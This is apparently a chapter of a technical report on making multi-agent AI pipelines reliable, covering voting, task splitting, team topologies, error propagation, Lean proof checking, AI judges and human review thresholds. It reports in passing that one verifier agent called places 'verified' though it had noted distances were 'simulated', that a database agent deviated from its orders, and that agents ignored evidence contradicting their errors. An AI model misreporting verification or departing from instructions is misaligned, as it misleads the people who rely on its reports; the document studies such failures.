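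Pushkin and Abbé chose a puzzle whose steps differ more in difficulty. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps a row of n red pieces with a row of n blue ones by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy, had it make one move per call, and voted until one answer led by three, much as in MAKER:

| Pieces per colour | Moves | One sample per move | Voting | Voting with lookahead |
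|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

A method that worked for a million moves of one puzzle failed within 200 moves of another. On most moves o4-mini almost never made a mistake, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, typically because it dropped a piece when copying out a long row of identical ones. Extra votes on those moves only confirmed the mistake. Each call was given only the current position, so later calls could not detect that a piece was missing.

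Lookahead restored some of the context that splitting had removed. When samples disagreed about a move, the researchers had the model predict eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and the one before it, and took the votes from those longer sequences. A model that got a move wrong when it came first sometimes got it right partway through a longer sequence. At 13 pieces per colour, this took about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting. The researchers also suggest numbering the pieces, which might remove the copying errors with far fewer tokens, but they didn't test it.

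The best piece can therefore be larger than one step. Without voting, GPT-5.2, a stronger OpenAI model, did better on the larger puzzles when each call made as many moves as it could than when each call made only one.

Voting has a more basic problem in much real work, because correct answers may not match. Two correct programs for the web shop's discount box will almost never be identical, so a vote that needs exact matches may never reach a result. *DIANOIA* (2026) found that voting among five samples gained only 2.0 points on a set of programming problems and 0.5 on a test of calling software functions. The web shop could instead run all the programs on the same orders and vote on the final prices, but a letter to a customer has no such output to compare.

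### When the split itself is wrong

MAKER's formulas take the division into steps as given. If the division is faulty, every sample of a step works from the same faulty assignment, so voting doesn't help.

Information can get lost between the pieces. Suppose the web shop splits the discount box into one piece that checks codes and another that calculates prices. The manager wrote in the request that codes don't apply to gift cards, but only the agent checking codes receives this sentence, and it has no access to the basket. The pricing agent's samples will then all agree on a discount for gift cards. Passing the original request to every agent is a simple precaution, and it greatly improved the inspector in the experiment by Bu and colleagues. However, it makes the prompts longer, which offsets part of the benefit of splitting.

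A task can also be split in the wrong place. *Five Fatal Assumptions* (Soundaramourty, Kilic and Chenchaiah, 2026) argues that AI projects are hard to divide because their parts are tightly coupled, so a change in one agent's output format can break the next agent's work without warning. The paper does not measure how often this happens, but the same problem is familiar in ordinary software.

Sometimes each agent works as its author intended, but the combined result is wrong. For example, the agent that checks discount codes might return "10", meaning 10%, and the pricing agent might subtract 10 euros. On an 80-euro order, the customer would get 2 euros too much off. Both agents would still pass their tests, because each test uses its author's interpretation of the number.

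Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, planted faults like these in a chain of dependent calculations carried out by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 30 runs for each kind of fault:

| Planted fault | Runs with a correct final result |
|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% |
| The assignment is ambiguous | 30% |
| Misleading material enters the context | 0% |
| Two agents' outputs conflict | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% |

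When a tool failed, the model did the calculation itself. When an assignment was ambiguous, it correctly guessed the intended operation about a third of the time. Retrying didn't fix the last three faults, because they were still there on the next attempt. With the same calculation presented as a loan application, recovery from tool faults fell to 70% and recovery from ambiguous assignments rose to 40%, but recovery from the last three stayed at zero.

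Chen and colleagues acknowledge that those zeros are partly due to the design, because an uncorrected error in such a chain always makes the final answer wrong. The main experiment also used one model in every role, with faults written into its prompts, instead of several agents working together. The contrast between tool faults and ambiguous assignments is more informative than the zeros, since the model had a real chance of recovering from both.

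A separate experiment compared 20 calculations done in one go with the same 20 split into three parts. The split version exposed all the intermediate results that a planner would need, while the unsplit version exposed only 37% of them. Both versions got every final answer right, so on tasks this easy, splitting made the work easier to inspect but no more accurate.

Comparing the whole pipeline's success rate with the product of its steps' success rates in isolation can reveal a bad split that testing the steps one at a time would miss. Pushkin and Abbé call the difference the compositionality gap, an existing term. If ten steps with voting are each right 99.9% of the time on their own, the pipeline should be right in 99% of runs. If it is right in only 93%, the missing six points probably come from the assignments, the handovers or the effect of working within a longer job, and a higher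 k will not recover them.

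## Changing the shape of the workflow

A designer can also change a pipeline's structure by moving a check, adding or removing agents, or replacing some agent steps with ordinary code. The evidence supports removing agents more often than it supports adding them.

### Four shapes and how they fail

Azevedo distinguishes four shapes, and a real pipeline can combine several of them:

| Shape | Example | How it fails |
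|---|---|---|
| Chain | One agent extracts figures, the next analyses them, a third writes the report | Each step loses some quality, and early errors carry through |
| Fan-out | Three agents translate the same product description | One error in the source spoils every branch |
| Diamond | Three agents analyse the same summary, and their answers come together again | The branches agree because they share an error |
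| Merge | A gate waits for three separate checks | One weak input holds back the result |

The ten-step pipeline is a chain, and its success rate is 73.7% because every step has to be right. In a fan-out, the number of outputs an error affects depends on where it occurs. Suppose one agent writes a product description and three others translate it, and each gets its own work right 97% of the time. In a thousand runs, about 30 faulty descriptions lead to 90 faulty translations. The three translators' own errors add only about 87 more.

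In a diamond, agreement between branches can look like independent confirmation even though they share a source. Suppose three agents read a summary of a contract and the pipeline takes the majority answer, again with every step correct 97% of the time. If each agent had its own summary, the majority would be wrong in about 10 runs in a thousand. With a shared summary, it would be wrong in about 33, 30 of them because the summary was wrong. Averages can hide this problem. In Azevedo's simulations, sharing a source lowered average quality at the merge by less than 1%, but quality fell by 29% when the source failed.

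Sharing a source can improve reliability when every branch must be right. With three branches, a shared summary raises success from 83% to 89%, because the summary errors then fall in the same runs. Azevedo's usual rule for merges multiplies the quality of the inputs, so it counts a shared error once per branch and gives 83%.

A merge's reliability also depends on how it combines its inputs. If three inputs are right 90%, 90% and 60% of the time and the result needs all three, it is right 49% of the time when errors are independent, and at most 60% when they coincide. If the merge instead averages three scores with equal weight, average quality is 80%.

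### Correcting the source or the gate

Azevedo recommends correcting a shared source before spending more effort on the final gate. For the translations, correcting one description saves three outputs.

The advantage is less obvious when everything merges into a single result. If the web shop's reviewer, three checks and gate are each right 97% of the time, and all five must be right, then 859 out of a thousand runs are correct. A perfect reviewer would raise this to 885, but so would perfecting any other single step. A check at the gate that repaired a fifth of all bad runs would do about as well.

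Correcting errors at the source is better when they become harder to recognise later in the pipeline. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the same program flagged 75% of altered figures at the first handover but 11% at the third. A checker that repaired errors at those rates would save about 20 runs in a thousand at the reviewer and 15 at the gate, even though the gate receives errors from all five steps.

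Correcting errors at their source is also better than a gate check when the source is by far the weakest step. In Azevedo's software workflow, correction raises the reliability of the reviewer's step from 62% to 90%. With the other four steps at 97%, this raises the whole pipeline's reliability from 55% to 80%. To match that, a gate check would have to repair more than half of all bad runs, and the three checks would have to run again on the repaired code.

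### One agent or a team

A more drastic change is to replace one agent with a team. The largest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which they revised in 2026. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, giving 260 combinations of model, benchmark and one of five architectures:

- a single agent;
- an independent team, whose members work separately before a last step joins their outputs without comparing them;
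- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator assigns work to the others and checks it;
- a decentralised team, whose members debate with one another;
- a hybrid team, with an orchestrator and some direct discussion.

The results varied enormously between tasks:

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
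| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |

The figures in the paper's headline range, +80.8% to −70.0%, are relative changes. In percentage points, the centralised team gained 28 on financial analysis and the independent team lost 40 on planning. Averaged over all tasks and team designs, the relative change was −0.3%.

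Financial analysis suits a team of agents because its parts don't depend on one another. One agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent working through the same sources in order covered fewer of them in depth.

In PlanCraft, the planning benchmark, agents make objects in the game Minecraft. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks of diorite on the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team divided the same job among three agents. One researched the recipe, although the lookup is instant. Another checked the inventory, although every agent could already see it. Only the third did any necessary work, and the messages between the agents used up part of the budget.

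Kim and colleagues report that they matched the compute given to single agents and teams, but the details suggest that teams often had more. According to the appendix, a single agent could use 10 iterations, while the sub-agents of a centralised team could use up to 45 in total. Centralised teams also had almost the same average success rate as single agents, but less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. Extra compute should help the teams, so the results where they did worse than single agents are more convincing than those where they did better.

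The researchers also fitted a formula to predict success from the model, task and architecture. It explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains about 36% (R² = 0.360).

Within the benchmarks, the full formula picked the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. It did worse on three newer models tested on web research. It predicted the hybrid team would be best for all three, but that team was best for none. Some kind of team still beat the single agent each time, with gains of 3 points for GPT-5.2 and 14 points for both Gemini 3 models.

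### Where extra agents stop helping

The study's best-known result is that adding agents tends to make things worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. In the study's formula, this threshold is the point where a penalty that grows with the single agent's success rate cancels the small benefit of adding agents.

The 45% figure is much less certain than it looks. The estimated benefit from more agents is 0.040, with a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could be zero. The penalty has a p-value of 0.004, but this rises to 0.105 when the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues call the effect robust because one term keeps a p-value of 0.004 under that stricter test, but that term only shows that tasks a single agent does well also tend to go well for teams.

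They also tested the threshold on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and in 15 it correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent. The combinations came from software repair and command-line work, where each score is based on only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 points. One exception to the average results was the office tasks, where single agents completed 63%, well above the threshold, but decentralised teams completed 66%.

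Some threshold is still plausible, for a reason set out by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*. Suppose agents that answer correctly with probability p discuss their answers. The discussion corrects a wrong agent with probability a and misleads a right one with probability b. Average accuracy then changes by

(1 − p) × a − p × b

which is positive only if p is below a / (a + b). If discussion corrects 30% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones, it helps below 75% accuracy and hurts above it. At 97%, as in the ten-step pipeline, it would cost almost 9 points. To break even, agents would have to be 32 times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. The model assumes that a and b stay the same however many colleagues are right, so the exact threshold will vary, but strong agents clearly have more to lose from discussion.

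### What the 17-fold figure measures

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. This cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents, because single agents already fail more than half the time, and even a team that failed every task would fail less than twice as often.

The figures are estimates, based on the text of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The paper puts the increase in failed tasks at a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Its own average success rates imply even smaller factors, from 0.98 for decentralised teams to 1.18 for independent ones. In the formula, the trace-level amplification factor alone had no clear link to success. A designer should therefore not multiply the pipeline's 3% step error rate by 17 or by 4.

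The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, lists 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, grouped into faulty specifications, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. Kim and colleagues built on this taxonomy and found that forgotten context accounted for 16% to 25% of errors in the baseline and 8% in centralised teams, where the orchestrator combines the findings. But teams also made coordination errors that a single agent cannot make, such as misreading a message or disagreeing about who should do what. These errors ranged from 1.8% in centralised teams to 12.4% in hybrid ones.

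### Later tests of agent teams

The strongest models in the main study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) is a more recent test of the threshold in customer service, where an agent must follow a written policy while a customer supplies information bit by bit. Yang and Shi published their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers, using six of the smaller models from three families. The team consisted of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on policy.

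The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and service type, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 points, with a confidence interval from 12 to 44. In the two combinations where the threshold predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. With no budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

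This is strong evidence against that particular team, but the team had a serious flaw. The orchestrator planned without seeing the tool descriptions, and the database agent deviated from about three quarters of its orders to change records. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment. The results also depended on the simulated customer. In one combination, switching to the benchmark's usual simulator turned a tie into a 10-point gain for the team. Finally, the results don't settle whether teams lose more as the single agent gets stronger.

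In simpler question-answering tests, much of the apparent advantage of a team of agents comes from making more calls to the model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single answer from one agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could also sample several answers. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, debate among five agents 71.5%, and a plain vote among five samples 74.7%. When all the agents have the same information, discussion gives them no new evidence.

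The evidence is mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports best scores of 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for a layered mixture of models, compared with 68.7% for voting, at comparable budgets. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) found that a split workflow for deciding how value-added tax applies beat a single agent with a similar budget by 6.5 points, but it treats the result as inconclusive because there were only 40 cases.

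A team of agents may outperform a single agent when the thinking budget is small. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 33% of questions correctly as a single agent and 46% as a sequence of agents when the requested budget was 100 thinking tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored 55% and the team 51%. The team's advantage at 100 tokens may not come from using several agents, because the team also wrote almost four times as much visible text at that budget.

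*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that, for business software, adding a separate planning agent helped weaker models modestly, but a single agent remained competitive and cost less. A designer should therefore start with one agent and add others only where they can work on separate information in parallel. When comparing a single agent with a team, the designer should give both the same budget.

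### How an error spreads between agents

When agents read one another's messages over several rounds, a false claim can spread much like an infection. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this for a single false claim. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. In the next round it is

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β × s_j(t))]

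where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The parameter β is the chance that one message from an agent relying on the claim persuades its reader. The parameter δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim, for example after checking it.

While few agents hold the claim, its spread grows from round to round if

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here A is a table of which agents read which others, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the connections reinforce one another. ρ(A) is 1 for two agents that read each other and 4 for five agents that all read one another.

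Xie and colleagues fitted the model to runs with planted errors. In the main version, β ranged from 0.37 in decentralised teams to 0.92 in layered ones, while δ never exceeded 0.025. Agents readily accepted false claims and hardly ever dropped them. With β at 0.37, two agents would have to drop a false claim more than 37% of the time to stop it from spreading. Five fully connected agents couldn't stop it at all, because δ would have to exceed 0.37 × 4, which is more than 1. Having fewer agents read each message may therefore help more than asking all of them to be careful.

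In a strict chain, where work only passes forwards, no agent reads output from a later step, so ρ(A) is zero and the condition is never met, but an error can still reach the end. If each handover passes it on 92% of the time, an error from the first of ten steps reaches the last 47% of the time.

### Whether stronger models defer more

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, a position paper by Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), argues that stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to challenge one another's mistakes. The researchers simulated 5,760 credit applications and passed each through four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, in all 24 possible orders. Small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. Models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9% of the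 time and corrected fewer than 0.1%.

Strong models may reach the same decision independently, so high agreement alone doesn't prove deference. The lack of correction is more worrying because, if it holds elsewhere, a chain of strong agents that review one another provides little more checking than its first member. The tests used older open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, on invented applications, so the tests need repeating with current models.

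Other results in the paper fit its argument less well. Bajaj and colleagues write that the order of the agents matters more as models grow, but approval rates varied by 59 percentage points across orders for small models and by 21 or more for large ones. Larger models also did better when four agents voted separately and a fifth made the final decision. This committee approved 95% of applicants with poor credit when it used a small Llama model, while with a large one it approved 75% of them and 90% of those with good credit. Both topology and model size affected the results, although the paper's full title says that safety and fairness do not depend on model scale.

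The experiment suggests that a designer can easily test any chain of reviewers by running the same cases with the agents in a different order and counting how many decisions change.

### Fewer agent steps

The simplest change is to replace agents with ordinary code in the steps where code is enough. If code can do six of the ten steps without error, only four uncertain steps remain, and the success rate rises from 73.7% to 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. In the web shop, code can run the tests, collect the results and apply the rule that a change ships only if every check passes. An agent still has to interpret the manager's request and write the program.

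To reach 95% by this method alone, the designer would have to replace nine of the ten steps, since even two agent steps succeed only 94.1% of the time. But shortening the chain makes the other remedies easier. With four agent steps, a stronger model has to cut the error rate per step from 3% to 1.27%, a factor of 2.4 rather than six. Voting also works better on a shorter chain. When one percentage point of each step's error was common to every sample, voting brought ten steps to only 90.1%, but it would bring four steps to 95.9%.

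Success rises to 88.5% only if the six replaced steps were as error-prone as the rest. The steps that are easiest to turn into code are often those that agents already do well. Suppose agents get six routine steps right 99.5% of the time and four difficult ones right 93.25% of the time, which still averages 97%. Replacing the routine steps then raises success only from 73.4% to 75.6%. A designer should measure each step's success rate before deciding which steps to replace.

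Code can also have bugs, and a bug affects every input of the same kind. But the code behaves the same way each time, so a developer can reproduce the bug and fix it once.

### Fixed routes and what they give up

A designer can also keep the agents but fix the order of their steps, so each agent decides only how to do its own. This lowers the workflow's entropy, the measure of unpredictability in Azevedo's autonomy buffer, and makes testing easier. If agents choose among eight equally common routes, a developer needs eight times as many runs to test each one as thoroughly as a single fixed route.

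In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) report that 16 of the 20 teams they interviewed used predefined workflows. One such system, which handles insurance approvals, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with rigorous automated tests.

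In the survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for about ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Short runs limit how far errors can build up before someone checks.

Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately give up capability to gain control. Their data show what teams with deployed systems chose, but the study has no comparable group of failed systems, so it can't show that fixed routes made the deployed ones succeed. Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks. The data are from April to November 2025, and teams with stronger models may now allow longer runs.

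Agents on a fixed route can't handle requests its designer didn't foresee. If a customer of the web shop wants to combine two discount codes and the route has no step for that, the agents may process the request as if it contained only one code. An agent that chose its own route might look up the rule or ask.

How much this lowers the success rate depends on how common such requests are. Suppose the fixed route has four agent steps and fails on every unusual request, while the flexible pipeline has ten and is equally reliable on all requests. The fixed route gives more correct results overall if fewer than about one in six requests are unusual. If 5% are unusual, the fixed route succeeds on 84% of all requests, compared with 73.7% for the flexible pipeline. If it can also recognise the unusual requests and pass them to a person who handles them correctly, the success rate rises to 89%.

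## Checking and human review inside the pipeline

Checkers miss some errors and spoil some correct work, whether they are programs, AI models or people. A designer should therefore treat each checker as another component of the pipeline, with its own error rates.

### What a given catch rate achieves

Suppose the designer puts a checker after each of the ten steps, and each checker repairs 65% of the new errors at its own step. The error rate per step falls from 3% to 1.05%, so 90.0% of runs are right (0.9895¹⁰). That still leaves twice as many bad runs as the user accepts. To reach 95%, each checker would have to repair 83% of the new errors. If code has already replaced six of the steps, repairing 65% is enough, because the four remaining agent steps succeed in 95.9% of runs.

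| Catch rate | Ten steps, new errors only | Four steps, new errors only | Ten steps, new and inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.7% | 88.5% | 73.7% |
| 50% | 86.0% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| 65% | 90.0% | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| 83% | 95.0% | 98.0% | 99.4% |

The last column assumes that checkers can also repair errors from earlier steps, as in Azevedo's recursion for the quality ceiling. This makes a large difference because early errors get many more chances of repair. If checkers repair only new errors, a mistake at the first step goes through one check and gets past it 35% of the time. If they also repair inherited errors, the mistake goes through ten checks and gets past all of them about once in 36,000 times. Most of the remaining bad runs, 1.6% of all runs, then come from errors at the last step, which has only one check after it.

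The ten checks must also miss different errors. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the later checks caught only about 6% of the errors the first had missed. Even if each later checker in the ten-step pipeline caught 6% of the errors the earlier ones missed, only about 92% of runs would be right. A designer can learn which column of the table applies by planting errors at the first step and counting how many reach the final output.

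False alarms matter more as the agents improve. If a checker repairs a share c of wrong outputs and spoils a share f of right ones, a step with raw success rate p delivers

p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × c

At 97% accuracy, 30 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong. A checker that fixes 65% of errors repairs about 20 of them, but spoiling 2% of the 970 correct outputs would cancel that gain. A checker that only flags outputs does less damage, but it can waste a lot of time. If it flags 65% of errors and 5% of correct outputs, about seven in ten flags are false.

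### Proofs that a computer checks

The best checkers available to agents are programs that verify mathematical proofs. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which people or agents can write a proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. If one step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof and the agent has to try again.

Teams of agents have used Lean to check very large proofs. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The work took 24 days and about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Earlier, in August, agents at Anthropic proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in about eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the final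 theorem depends on 29,511 intermediate ones.

For a 95% chance that all 29,511 are right, no more than about one in 575,000 can be wrong after checking. No agent needs to be that reliable, because an agent can keep trying until Lean accepts its proof. If each attempt is right with probability p, and the checker accepts a share f of wrong attempts, the share of accepted work that is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

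A checker can make up for a weak agent only if it rejects nearly all wrong attempts. If an agent succeeds on one attempt in ten and the checker accepts 10% of wrong attempts, only 53% of the accepted work is right. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong attempts, 92% is right. If it accepts none, all the accepted work is right, and getting a right result takes an average of ten attempts.

Anthropic later repeated the proof with less outside direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents proved the theorem in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first run. The agents had a list of 60 statements to prove, and a grader checked each proof they submitted to the team's shared copy. The two runs' times aren't directly comparable, because the second team started with 47 proved lemmas from the first run. But no researcher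 steered the second team, so its success is good evidence that agents can sustain a very long project when the checking is strong enough.

Lean checks that a proof is valid, but not that the statement being proved means what was intended. An agent could therefore produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem, much as the web shop's agents could correctly implement a mistaken expiry rule. In Anthropic's first run, agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* also reports that a separate program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's community library.

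Fermat's theorem is short enough for a person to compare by eye. The classification of finite simple groups has to define 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, so people have far more to check. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, a participant in an earlier project with an AI prover said that his team had checked the critical statements by hand.

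Software around the checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as checked. The fault, since fixed, was in a text function whose compiled version did not match its logical definition. Lean's core checker was sound, and the trick was visible in Lean's list of the proof's assumptions, which included an extra one. Anthropic's proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent checkers also accepted it.

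*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ways of checking research by AI, with formal verifiers at the top, followed by software tests and physical experiments, and human judgement and a model's own opinion near the bottom. It also reports that 83% of 24 research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run, and a checker can do little with a result without that evidence.

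A designer can often make an output easier to check by asking for it in a different form. A written promise of a refund is hard for a program to assess. If the agent also has to supply the order number, the amount and the rule that allows the refund, ordinary code can look up all three. The agent may still have chosen the wrong rule, but the code will catch an invented order or an amount above the purchase price.

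### AI judges and self-correction

For work that no test covers, such as a letter or a business plan, the only automatic checker may be another model. How many errors an AI judge catches depends heavily on what it is given to read. Bu and colleagues' inspector, for example, helped only when it could see the original problem. Even a strong model may correct very little, as in Bajaj and colleagues' simulated credit reviews.

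Models are also poor at judging their own work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether a patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to search the patient's record, give a verdict and state its confidence. As on Princeton's leaderboard, that confidence was a weak guide to mistakes. On the half of the cases used to measure this, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the system. The more accurate systems did no better on this measure, so a stronger model won't necessarily be better at assessing its own work.

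Agents also often fail to use the evidence they already have. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to the first fault, which occurred a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on this evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it. In other runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the places as verified.

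An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but this never led to a full repair. In 17 of those runs, the agent at fault or its orchestrator flagged the deviation. The usual response was to retry or make a new plan, but the new plan tended to rely on the same false belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop came back in another form.

This also limits how much checkpoints, or saved states that a pipeline can return to, can help. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the assignment or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it after the restore. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have detected 74% of the failures. That figure is a judgement based on what evidence was visible, and nobody tested it by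 rerunning the agents with such a judge.

A separate instance of Claude annotated each run, and the study has no figure for how well its labels agree with people's. As a partial check, the researchers compared 88 of Claude's starting points with the steps that human annotators had earlier marked as decisive. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs. They needn't match exactly, because the labels answer slightly different questions, but the study's precise percentages deserve some caution.

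The study also can't be used to estimate a catch rate, because it includes only failed runs. If agents repaired nine errors in ten, most of the repaired runs would have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The study does show that a better-informed checker could have seen many of the errors that survived.

Some failures could be detected without any judgement. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the data, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the orchestrator, and in 25 of those the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a simple text search. A few lines of code that blocked any final answer after a crash would have prevented them.

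### Human reviewers and their limits

People miss errors too, even in work that experts study closely. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to about 15,000 pages. While translating it, Axiom's team found 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that they had to resolve, and many smaller slips.

Human review also has limited capacity. In Azevedo's simulations, a shortage of review capacity lowered quality by 10.6 percentage points, about three times as much as the next most damaging problem. To find out how much review a pipeline needs, let r be the share of outputs that somebody reviews. Then

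delivered quality = raw + (1 − raw) × c × r

Setting this equal to the required quality and solving for r gives the review threshold:

r = (p_min − raw) / ((1 − raw) × c)

For a required quality of 0.80, a raw success rate of 0.55 and a catch rate of 0.65, reviewers need to review at least 0.25 / 0.2925, or about 85%, of the outputs. If they can review only 70%, the pipeline will miss its target.

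Fatigue and over-trust are easy to include in the formula because both lower the catch rate. In this example, if the reviewers' catch rate drops from 65% to 55%, the threshold rises above 100%, and they can't reach the target even by reviewing everything. Working faster may not help either. A reviewer with eight hours can spend more than five and a half minutes on each of 85 outputs but only three minutes on each of 160, and will probably miss more errors at the faster pace.

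Over-trust is a particular danger when an agent is usually right. At 97% success, someone who approves every output without reading it will be right 97 times in a hundred and may not learn of the other three errors for months. If a reviewer who normally catches 65% of errors reads only four outputs in five and approves the rest unread, the real catch rate is 52%, even though the log has a person's approval for every output. Planting a few known errors among the real work is one way to measure how many errors reviewers catch, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

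Suppose the only check in the ten-step pipeline is a person who reviews every run at the end. To raise the success rate from 73.7% to 95%, the reviewer has to repair 81% of the bad runs. A reviewer who repairs 65% of them raises it to only 90.8%. If the pipeline had only four agent steps, the same reviewer could reach 95% by checking 87% of runs.

### Sending only doubtful cases to people

The review threshold assumes that reviewers pick outputs at random. They can do better if something indicates which outputs are likely to be wrong. Under selective escalation, the pipeline accepts some outputs automatically and sends the doubtful ones to a person. If the share sent to review is r, the accepted outputs are right with probability s, and the reviewed ones end up right with probability h, then

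reliability = (1 − r) × s + r × h

READY, Chatrath and colleagues' method, chooses which outputs to escalate and then tests that choice on separate cases. In the clinical audits, the researchers ran every agent on all 750 cases and recorded its verdict, its stated confidence and whether it was right. They split the cases at random into two sets of 375. On the first set, they looked for the confidence threshold that sent the fewest cases to people while exceeding the target by at least five percentage points. They then applied that threshold, unchanged, to the second set.

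A good average on the second half is not enough to qualify. The method calculates a lower confidence bound for the system's reliability, and the bound itself has to reach the target. These are four of the results for a target of 76%:

| System | Accuracy alone, first half | Cases sent to review | Reliability with review, second half | Lower bound | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
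| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human review because its confidence predicts its mistakes less well. If reviewers had chosen cases at random, they would have had to check nearly half of either system's cases to reach the first-half goal of 81%. Choosing cases by confidence reduced the share needing review by about 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and about nine for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different confidence levels, so no threshold was usable short of reviewing every case.

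The second test matters for a model like GLM-5.2, whose estimated reliability was just above the target, because 375 cases were too few to rule out a true figure below it. The five-point margin is needed because a threshold chosen for doing well on one sample will usually do slightly worse on the next. Across the range of targets the researchers tried, 95% of thresholds qualified with the margin and only 46% without it. The designer can't adjust a failed threshold and retest it on the same cases, because they would no longer be independent evidence.

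All these results depend on the assumption that human reviewers would resolve 90% of escalated cases correctly. Chatrath and colleagues did not have people review those cases. GPT-5.5 would still qualify if the true figure were 66%, but GPT-5.6 Luna would fail if it were below 89%. Since escalated cases are likely to be harder than average, a company should measure its reviewers' success on those cases rather than on a general sample.

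The assumption also limits the whole system. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and accepted work is less reliable than that, no threshold can raise overall accuracy above 90%. Even to meet a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people.

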